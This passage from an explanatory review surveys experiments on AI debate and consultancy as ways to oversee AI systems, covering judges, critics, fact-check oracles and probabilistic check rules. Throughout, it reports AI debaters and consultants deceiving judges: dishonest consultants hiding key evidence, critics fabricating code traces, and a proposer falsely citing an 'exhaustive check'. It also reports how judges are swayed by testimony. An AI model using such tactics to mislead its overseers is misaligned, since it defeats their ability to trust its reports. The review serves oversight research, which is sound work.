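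Judges did worse in human consultancy than in debate, although they saw more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote heavily because judges have little reason to trust their claims without evidence. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need less evidence. Giving unrefuted claims more credence is reasonable only if opponents catch most unsupported claims.

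Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The researchers found that in 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning did bring it out in some sessions, but a judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask for, and a consultant can answer with a genuine but irrelevant passage. In a debate, the opponent can quote the key evidence.

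The opponent doesn't always do so. In 46% of the mistakes in human debate, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument the honest debater made. These percentages are based on few mistakes. The accuracy figures imply about 25 in each format, so 52% is about 13 consultancies and 46% is about 11 debates.

Judges also stopped too soon. A quarter of the mistakes in debate came after a single round, and another 8% came when the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. Either way, the opponent had no chance to answer. Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round in both situations.

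The researchers did not tell judges to punish every false statement, since an honest debater might have misread the story, but judges tended to decide strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This is some evidence that being caught hurt a debater's chances, although at least one debater with the right answer lied deliberately, believing it would help. The ten-point gain is in the judges' verdicts, and the researchers did not count how often debaters overstated what a passage showed.

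The GPT-4 debates showed no advantage over consultancy. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated passages it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. GPT-4 was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, so an opponent had little deception to uncover.

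Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why they found a benefit from debate and Parrish and colleagues didn't. The judges in the Michael study could ask questions and extend the debate, so a debater always had to expect another challenge. These judges also depended on the debaters for everything they knew about the story, whereas the judges in the Parrish study had 90 seconds to skim it and may have learned more from the text than from the arguments.

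### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, language models did much better in the same kind of experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate QuALITY questions for three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words each per turn. A consultant could write 300 words per turn, so every transcript had the same 900-word limit. The program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified ones.

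| Judge | Question and answers only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the whole story got 92.5% right, so debate closed more than half of the accuracy gap between knowing nothing about the story and having all of it. The human results come from 21 judges. The researchers selected them from a group of 30 based on how much the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Selecting them by accuracy would have required the correct answers, which nobody would have in real oversight.

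Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model, which could not see the story, choose the one most likely to convince a judge. A similar selection method made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more persuasive and slightly less accurate in one-on-one conversations with people. The effect in consultancy was similar. Selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and judge accuracy fell.

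In debate the result was the opposite. The researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection, and gave each debater separate ratings for arguing right and wrong answers. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. The judge was also right more often when two copies of a persuasive debater faced each other. Adding an opponent therefore changed which side gained from extra persuasive skill.

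This is encouraging for deterrence, because a debater under pressure to persuade would have a reason to argue for the truth. But the experimenters assigned the sides in these debates, so the debaters could not choose the true one. Selection also did not train the models, since it only picked among arguments they could already write. Other researchers have since trained debaters on the same stories.

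Khan and colleagues also had a model criticise a draft argument and then use the criticism to rewrite it. This made debaters less persuasive than choosing the best of several drafts did. Deterrence depends on useful critiques, and the researchers suggest that writing one is harder than recognising a good argument.

The choice of questions also helped the honest side. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. The story therefore contained a clear answer, and usually a passage that pointed to it. Debaters can overstate the evidence more easily when a text only suggests an answer.

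### When the judge lacks skill

The judges in these experiments lacked information, and most could have answered the questions if they could have read the story. A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow them. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations, using language models as debaters and weaker language models as judges. Some questions were about a text that only the debaters could read. Others involved mathematics, code, logic or images, and for these the judge had the same material as the debaters but was less able to work with it.

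On questions about a hidden text, debate did better than both consultancy and letting the judge answer alone. On the other questions, debate still beat assigned consultancy, a weak baseline, but its results against a judge working alone were mixed.

A quote helps most when the judge lacks facts. A judge who has never seen the test log learns a good deal from one line of it, but if the judge already has the log, the code and the specification and can't follow the code, quoting line 14 adds no new information. The critic may still help by directing attention to that line, which is the purpose of narrowing a dispute. The judge then has to decide whether line 14 is wrong, and a judge without the skill to decide will rely on something else, such as which debater sounds more competent.

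Many overstatements raise this second kind of difficulty. When the coding system says that 40 passed tests show the module is correct, everybody can see the test results, and the dispute is about how much they show. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results are therefore more relevant to overstatement than the large gains on stories hidden from the judge, although their study also measured only the judge's answers.

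### Published sources and disputed facts

In the story experiments, the judge had no prior opinion and one text contained all the evidence. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues relaxed both conditions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Their main study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had labelled true or false by comparing them with journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work could easily misjudge this claim.

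The judges were 68 people recruited online. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then discussed the claim for three rounds, either with two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or with one copy that argued for an assigned side, and could ask questions in each round. Every copy had relevant reference sources and had to cite them. There were 448 sessions in each format.

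| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate left judges about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. The difference was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the second could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change. It gives debate an advantage of 4 to 10% across COVID-19 and climate claims, with the COVID-19 result at the top of that range.

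A single adviser with genuine sources could often talk the judge out of a right answer. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and the judge gave up the right answer in about half of them. Judges with mainstream views did so in about 60% of their 76 sessions, so a broadly accurate picture of the subject gave them little protection. Across all their sessions, these judges went from a right answer to a wrong one 22.9% of the time with a consultant and 8.6% of the time with two debaters.

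Debate protected correct beliefs better than it corrected mistaken ones. Among judges who were at least 70% confident and wrong at the start, 33.3% changed to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that an opponent helps people give up a firmly held mistake. A consultant arguing for the right answer has three rounds without an opponent, whereas in a debate one debater always defends the judge's mistake.

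Judges were also too confident in both formats, especially when they claimed more than 80% certainty. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

Rahman and colleagues had two language models identify the persuasive strategies in the transcripts. Both models found an appeal to conflicting evidence in 67% of the claims that judges debated, but both found an argument about inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7 or 8%. The debaters thus mostly answered evidence with other evidence, and less often attacked the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Exposing an overstatement depends mainly on attacking that reasoning, because contrary evidence can make a judge doubt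 the conclusion without showing that the first debater claimed more than its source supports.

It is also harder to check what a scientific citation supports than what a line in a story supports. Suppose a debater cites a laboratory study of how many particles pass through cotton and concludes that cloth masks don't prevent infection. The citation may be accurate even though the study never measured infection. To show that the study is also unrepresentative, the opponent has to know what else researchers have published, whereas in the story experiments it only had to read the same story. The judge answered 70% of two-choice questions correctly after debate, which suggests that published sources still left much room for error. The tasks differ too much to compare this result directly with the 88% that Khan and colleagues report.

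In a second study, GPT-4o acted as the judge. After debates it was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers gave it the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew this description and could tailor their arguments to it. Debaters could have used the judge's beliefs to mislead it, but there was no visible sign that these models, which had not been trained to win debates, did so.

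### Giving the judge a few fact-checks

A judge could also look up facts itself instead of waiting for the debaters to quote them. In 2026 a researcher working alone tested this with debates about three imaginary continents. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a description of about a page for each continent and a total of 106 questions that required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate, which produced 318 transcripts. One copy defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

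The judge could not see the description. After reading the transcript, it could check a limited number of factual statements with an "oracle". The oracle was another copy of the 70-billion-parameter model that had the description and had to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either the same 70-billion-parameter model or an older Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

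| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

With no checks, the larger judge was almost always right. Two checks raised the dishonest side's wins from about 6 debates to about 30. Both judges' error rates rose by 7.5 percentage points, though the smaller judge made far more mistakes to begin with.

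The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them, and found two main causes. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the oracle rejected a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid, but not whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which undermined the honest debater's case.

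In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better case. One question, for example, was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country relative to its rival. The oracle might confirm the dishonest debater's statement that the country lost its supply of tin. That would be little help in deciding which country came out ahead, because the blockade also led the first country to develop its own iron industry and cost the rival 60% of its toll revenue. Verified quotes can lead to the same mistake, because a judge may take a quote's accuracy as support for the conclusion attached to it.

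A judge who reasoned carefully would have changed its mind much less often. Suppose, with invented figures, that the oracle rejects every false statement but also 5% of true ones, that everything the honest debater says is true, and that one in ten of the dishonest debater's factual statements is false. The oracle then rejects 5% of the honest debater's statements and 14.5% of the dishonest debater's. A "no" is less than three times as likely for the dishonest side, so a judge who was 98% sure of the right answer should still be about 94% sure after the oracle rejects a statement from the side defending it. A "yes" for the dishonest side should raise the judge's estimate that this side is right from 2% to only about 2.2%. The language models probably gave the result of a check far more weight than this, perhaps because it was the only information they had that didn't come from a debater.

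The dishonest side won none of the 39 debates with 20 checks, but 39 debates are too few to show that 20 checks are better than none. If its true win rate were 5.3%, the rate seen with five checks, it would still win none of 39 about 12% of the time. If the rate were 1.9%, as seen with no checks, it would win none nearly half the time. It is still plausible that a judge who can ask about most of a one-page description will rarely go wrong.

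The experiment has other limits. One person ran it with two Llama 3 models on invented worlds, and nobody trained the debaters to win. The oracle's errors account for much of the harm to the larger judge, and the researcher sees them more as a design flaw than as a deep weakness of debate. A better oracle would have replied "not addressed" in the iron penalty case. But people also misread fact-checks and trust a speaker more after confirming something that doesn't matter.

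The iron penalty also shows that deterring unsupported claims can conflict with reaching accurate verdicts. If the text did not mention whether there was a dispute, the honest debater's "without dispute" was a small overstatement. A rule against unsupported claims should penalize those two words, but the debater should not lose the whole debate over them when the rest of its case is sound, because the user then gets the wrong answer. A judge who could only name a winner could not impose the smaller penalty, whereas one who scored individual statements could have marked this one down and still decided for the honest side.

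The judge in this experiment chose what to check after the debate was over, when neither debater could object to the choice or to the oracle's reply. Irving and colleagues proposed a procedure in which the opponent chooses which claim to dispute. An honest opponent would have no reason to use a check on the lost tin, and it could have explained that the text did not mention a dispute over the iron either way. Letting opponents choose would make better use of a few checks, provided that judges check what an opponent tells them instead of taking its word for it.

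## Judges who verify and judges who take a debater's word

When a critic objects to a claim, a judge can test the objection or take it on trust. Suppose the critic says that a shipping module charges nothing for a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms. The judge can work through the code for such a parcel to see what it charges. Or the judge can note that the critic reports a bug and the proposer denies it, and may side with the critic for sounding more certain. Elasky and colleagues describe this as the difference between treating objections as claims to verify and treating them as testimony to summarise, and use it to explain why critics help some judges and not others.

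A judge who relies only on testimony cannot deter overstatement if critics are willing to object to everything. In the invented calculation used earlier, modest claims win 60% of the time and overstated ones 80%, and both fall to 20% after a successful attack. Suppose the critic attacks every claim, and a judge who checks nothing accepts a share *x* of the attacks whatever their merit. The modest claim then wins 0.6 − 0.4*x* of the time and the overstated claim 0.8 − 0.6*x*. The overstated claim does better for every *x* below 1, so even a judge who accepts most attacks still rewards exaggeration. At *x* = 0.5, the overstated claim wins 50% of the time and the modest claim 40%.

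A judge who trusts the critic does much better if the critic objects only with good reason, because the objections then fall mostly on unsupported claims. But this deters unsupported claims only if the critic is honest, and a critic rewarded for winning has a motive to object to well-supported claims too. Accurate verdicts in an experiment with honest critics therefore don't show that a dishonest critic couldn't mislead the judge.

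### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact grid that follows from it. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The critic gave an opening assessment, and then the debaters gave two rounds of speeches. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer alone.

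They scored the judge by macro-F1. For right answers, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were correct, and recall is the share of right answers it approved. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The strongest proposer solved 73.7% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved all its answers would be right that often but have a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

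The table compares consultancy with debate for the five pairings of debaters and judge. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all verdicts | Correct verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
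| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the changes in the last two are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate.

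Most of debate's benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. With the larger Qwen debaters, about a quarter of the answers were wrong. The judge approved roughly three in five of those after consultancy and one in three after debate, while it rejected right answers about equally often in both. Consultancy tends to make judges more likely to approve an answer. When Opus 4.5 saw an answer without any defence, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of the time and wrongly approved 16.0%. Seeing the consultant's explanation cut wrong rejections to 2.5% but raised wrong approvals to 27.7%.

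Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions are met. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the pairings where debate helped, but not in the others. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

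In one programming task, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's code set the minimum total at *n*, but the correct minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the sample inputs from the problem and approved the code. In the debate, the critic gave the correct minimum. The judge derived it independently, then made up a three-node case that neither debater had tried and found that the code built a tree with the wrong total.

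The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, wrongly rejected a similar objection. The critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The right output was 1 and the program printed 4, though the critic mistakenly said it would print 0. The judge wrote out a table of results in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

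Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Both could also reflect how capable the models are in general. The figures for checking come from one language model, Claude Opus, which read samples of transcripts and answered a fixed questionnaire about each. No human has yet verified its labels. Each figure has a sampling error of about 10 to 13 percentage points, which is too small to explain the fall from 82% to 31% but might explain the fall from 67% to 53%.

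### Little gain from rebuttals

The researchers also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment. For the three pairings that gained, it led to the same verdict as the full debate on 94–99% of questions. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, which also takes less compute to produce. Elasky and colleagues recommend using the shorter version to label answers, but only after testing on questions with known answers whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

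If a proposer escalated its claims, it would do so in its rebuttals. In the pairings that gained, the proposer's later speeches rarely changed the outcome, so exaggerating in them would have helped it little. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, was easier to sway. Adding the rebuttals moved 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, without improving macro-F1. The experiment didn't record whether the proposers strengthened their claims in those speeches.

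The result also does not show that rebuttals are useless for deterrence. A proposer that expects a challenge to its reply may write a more careful reply, and one trained to expect a challenge may write a more careful initial answer. These debaters were prompted but not trained, so they had not learned from earlier defeats. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to labelling finished answers.

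### Checking the critic or copying it

The accuracy of the verdicts doesn't show whether judges checked the critics or copied them. Judges in the three successful pairings were right on 88%, 92% and 81% of questions, and would have been right on 89%, 91% and 78% if they had simply repeated the critic's opinion.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares how well judges did when the critic was right and when it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing. The researchers conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion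 even though the prompt asked it to verify the solution for itself.

This seems to contradict their other finding that the larger Qwen judge checked nearly every correct verdict. One possible explanation is that critics err mostly on hard questions, which the judge would often get wrong anyway. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing and may share blind spots. Or the judge may have checked only what a debater presented. In at least 89% of the transcripts where judges approved wrong answers to the logic puzzles, the judge tested the answer against the proposer's rule without testing the rule itself, a check that would catch an arithmetic slip but miss an unsupported premise.

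Critics sometimes raised false objections too. They disputed a correct answer in fewer than 2% of debates on the logic puzzles, but in 3% to 11% of those on the programming problems. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updated a counter, and reported that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that can't run the code has difficulty recognising a fabricated trace, whereas a false claim about a grid puzzle tends to conflict with the visible examples.

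Telling a judge to verify can also make it fabricate. The original prompt told judges to be suspicious of a proposer's defence and to trace a worked example before reaching a verdict. Under this prompt, the larger Qwen judge sometimes overruled a proposer and critic who had both correctly approved a program. In one debate, it said the program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line just above prevented this. No single instruction made both judges verify reliably. Removing the suspicious instructions raised the Qwen judge's macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy and from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate, but it made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because that judge produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

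The critic helps a more capable judge less. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the debaters' own model, the judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate.

### The mathematics results

The later post adds three pairings on competition mathematics. Debate beat full consultancy in two of them, which brings the total to five of eight. But debate compares less favourably with showing the judge the answer alone. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

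| Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after hearing the consultant's defence than when they read only the answer. Adding a critic in debate only brought gpt-oss back to its answer-only performance, and the smallest judge still did worse than with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with the critic than with just the answer.

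In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who approves and rejects about equally often, so it could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also raised plain accuracy, by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the logic puzzles and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code. The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 2.5 points for the larger Qwen models and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The team also calculated that differences in how readily the Qwen judge approved answers would account for about one point of its 14-point gain on code.

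The same commenter called the procedure "a scaffolded grader" instead of adversarial debate, because the critic may agree and both debaters can win. The authors accepted that their debate is not adversarial. Their results show that a judge can benefit from an independent critic that is trying to be right. They are limited evidence about deterrence, because the critics in these experiments had little reason to mislead anyone.

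Scoring only the final answer can also hide overstatements. In earlier mathematics trials by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer claimed without proof that a certain kind of sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted the claim and moved on to the arithmetic. The final answer was right, but the main step had no support. In another debate, the answer was wrong, and the critic said that an "exhaustive check" had confirmed it. The researchers saw these cases as a reason to grade the reasoning as well as the answer, and left final-answer mathematics out of their main study.

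### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges can also rely on their prior beliefs instead of checking an argument, a tendency called belief bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could overcome this bias. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, and many more with language models as judges.

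The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations a second. For each, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements, with one statement in each pair fitting each belief. For example, someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably think that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight. The true statement is that it banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

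Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing they learned in one session could affect another. About half held the true general belief and half the false one. They chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Comparing each judge's two answers separates the debate's effect from what the judge already knew. Balancing the two beliefs let the researchers count true beliefs that judges abandoned as well as false ones that they corrected.

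Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a change that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges became more confident. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand. This suggests that the correction carried over, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

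The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Judges who lost faith in their first answer and then tossed a coin would have risen to 50%. Judging by the percentages, this group had about 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. With samples of this size, chance could produce the nine-point gap between the groups after debate and after consultancy. The result is still consistent with the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which debate also helped people and a single adviser did not.

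Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of the participants who read a debate and answered about the same statement, 61.3% were right. The figure was 74.0% among those who reported a confidence of at least 75. A supervisor could use confidence to decide which verdicts to act on, though about a quarter of the confident judges' answers were still wrong.

### AI judges with and without a planted belief

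When language models judged the same debates without being told what to believe, the results varied by model. The models mostly knew the facts already, which left less room for improvement.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

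Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, went from answering most of the questions correctly to doing slightly worse than a coin toss on them.

Carro and colleagues also put the true or false general belief in the models' instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged a single consultant, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. Both figures moved towards 50%, as one would expect if the judge gave some credit to whatever a lone speaker told it. After a debate, its accuracy rose slightly from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, apparently because it sided with the debater it already agreed with.

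If judges generally behaved like this, an opponent's objection would fail whenever the overstated claim fit the judge's existing belief. But other models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the false belief, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate. The method is also imperfect, because the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view for strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

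### Panels of judges

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues first combined individual answers into votes without discussion. The accuracy of human majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest any human group reached. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from participants in the other experiments, so the votes are not independent evidence that debate works.

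Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. Small groups that met with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after their discussion. People who discussed the question with two language models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which two of the three judges had received the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority after the debate were about ten times as likely to change their answer as those in the majority. When the panels didn't have to agree, minority judges gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. The judges were treating one another's verdicts as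 testimony, and judges who had checked nothing could persuade a correct judge to change its answer.

Panels of different models did better than panels of identical ones. With seven judges, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the identical panels' accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear which difference helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. Extra judges are useful when they make different mistakes, but copies of one model mostly make the same mistakes.

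### Accepting a claim only on the checks it has passed

Another approach is to stop the judge from counting testimony as evidence. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose a rule under which a person accepts a model's claim only after it has passed enough checks. There is one model and no opponent. The model can explain itself at any length, but its explanations can only suggest what to check and don't count as evidence themselves.

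For a check to count, a false claim must have a known chance of failing it, however cleverly the model answers. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The review follows these rules:

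1. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*.
2. One failed check ends the review, and the person rejects the claim.
3. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they are prepared to run.
4. If the person runs out of time first, they reject the claim.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim succeeds with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far. If the claim is false, the evidence can't grow on average, so it seldom reaches the threshold.

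This can save work when checking a large matrix multiplication, for example. A person can test whether *A* × *B* = *C* without redoing the multiplication. They pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiply *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and compare this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2. With perfect arithmetic, five such checks reduce the risk of accepting a wrong product to at most 1/32, or about 3%.

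These rules prevent escalation during a review because the claim has to stay fixed, and changing it starts a new review with the evidence back at 1. Suppose the coding system claims that its module misprices fewer than one order in ten. If that is false, a randomly chosen order comes out right at most 90% of the time, and the chance of 29 correct orders in a row is below 5%. A person who accepts that risk and can work out the right charges may therefore accept the claim after 29 correct orders chosen at random. They can't accept "the module is correct" on this evidence, since a module that fails on one order in a million would pass nearly every such test. The 40 tests that the system chose don't count, because nobody knows how likely a faulty module was to fail them.

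Random checks don't always reduce the work. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule, where an organiser draws requirements at random and checks that no speaker has to be in two places at once. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one of them, a single draw misses the conflict 95% of the time, and it takes 59 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 20 would be quicker and certain to find it. Random checking saves effort only when one small check can reveal an error that might be anywhere, as with the matrices.

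Extra checks also make true claims more likely to be rejected. Each check gives the model another chance to answer badly and the person another chance to make a mistake, and a single failure means rejection. In the matrix test with a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, if the model answers 99% of requests adequately, a person who carries out 99% of checks correctly needs five checks, and a true claim is guaranteed to pass at least 90% of the time. A person who gets only 90% of checks right needs six, and the guarantee drops to 50%. Breaking a large check into small ones makes each one easier, but leaves the person less time for each. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

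The guarantee is only as reliable as the figures for *q* and *c*, which someone has to justify separately for every task. The figure for *c* must hold even when the model is trying to confuse the person. In the researchers' own tests, one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions, and no human took part. The answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

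The same rule could be used in a debate, with the critic suggesting some of the checks. Zhang and colleagues show that a person can follow up suspicions raised in the dialogue and keep the guarantee, as long as each check has a fixed chance of being a random one. If half the matrix checks are random and the others catch nothing, *q* rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the number of checks needed for a 5% risk rises from 5 to 11. A good critic could find the error much sooner, since one failed check is enough to reject the claim. Bad suggestions could waste the person's time but couldn't talk them into accepting anything. But nobody knows how to design a check with a known chance of failing when a claim like "the release is safe" is false, so a person following these rules would never accept such a claim.

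## Whether debaters grow more confident as they argue

Most debate experiments record the judge's decision but not how the debaters' confidence changes. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked language models after every speech how likely they were to win, and found that arguing against an opponent usually made the models more confident.

### Private bets on winning

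In early 2025, ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated six policy motions, such as whether governments should stop running space activities themselves and regulate private companies instead. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In each round, neither model saw the other's speech until it had written its own. In its rebuttal, a model had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. After each speech, the model privately bet from 0 to 100 that it would win and explained its choice.

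Prasad and Nguyen ran four versions of their experiment, with 60 debates in each. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself and was told so. In one of these three, the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, both sides could see the bets.

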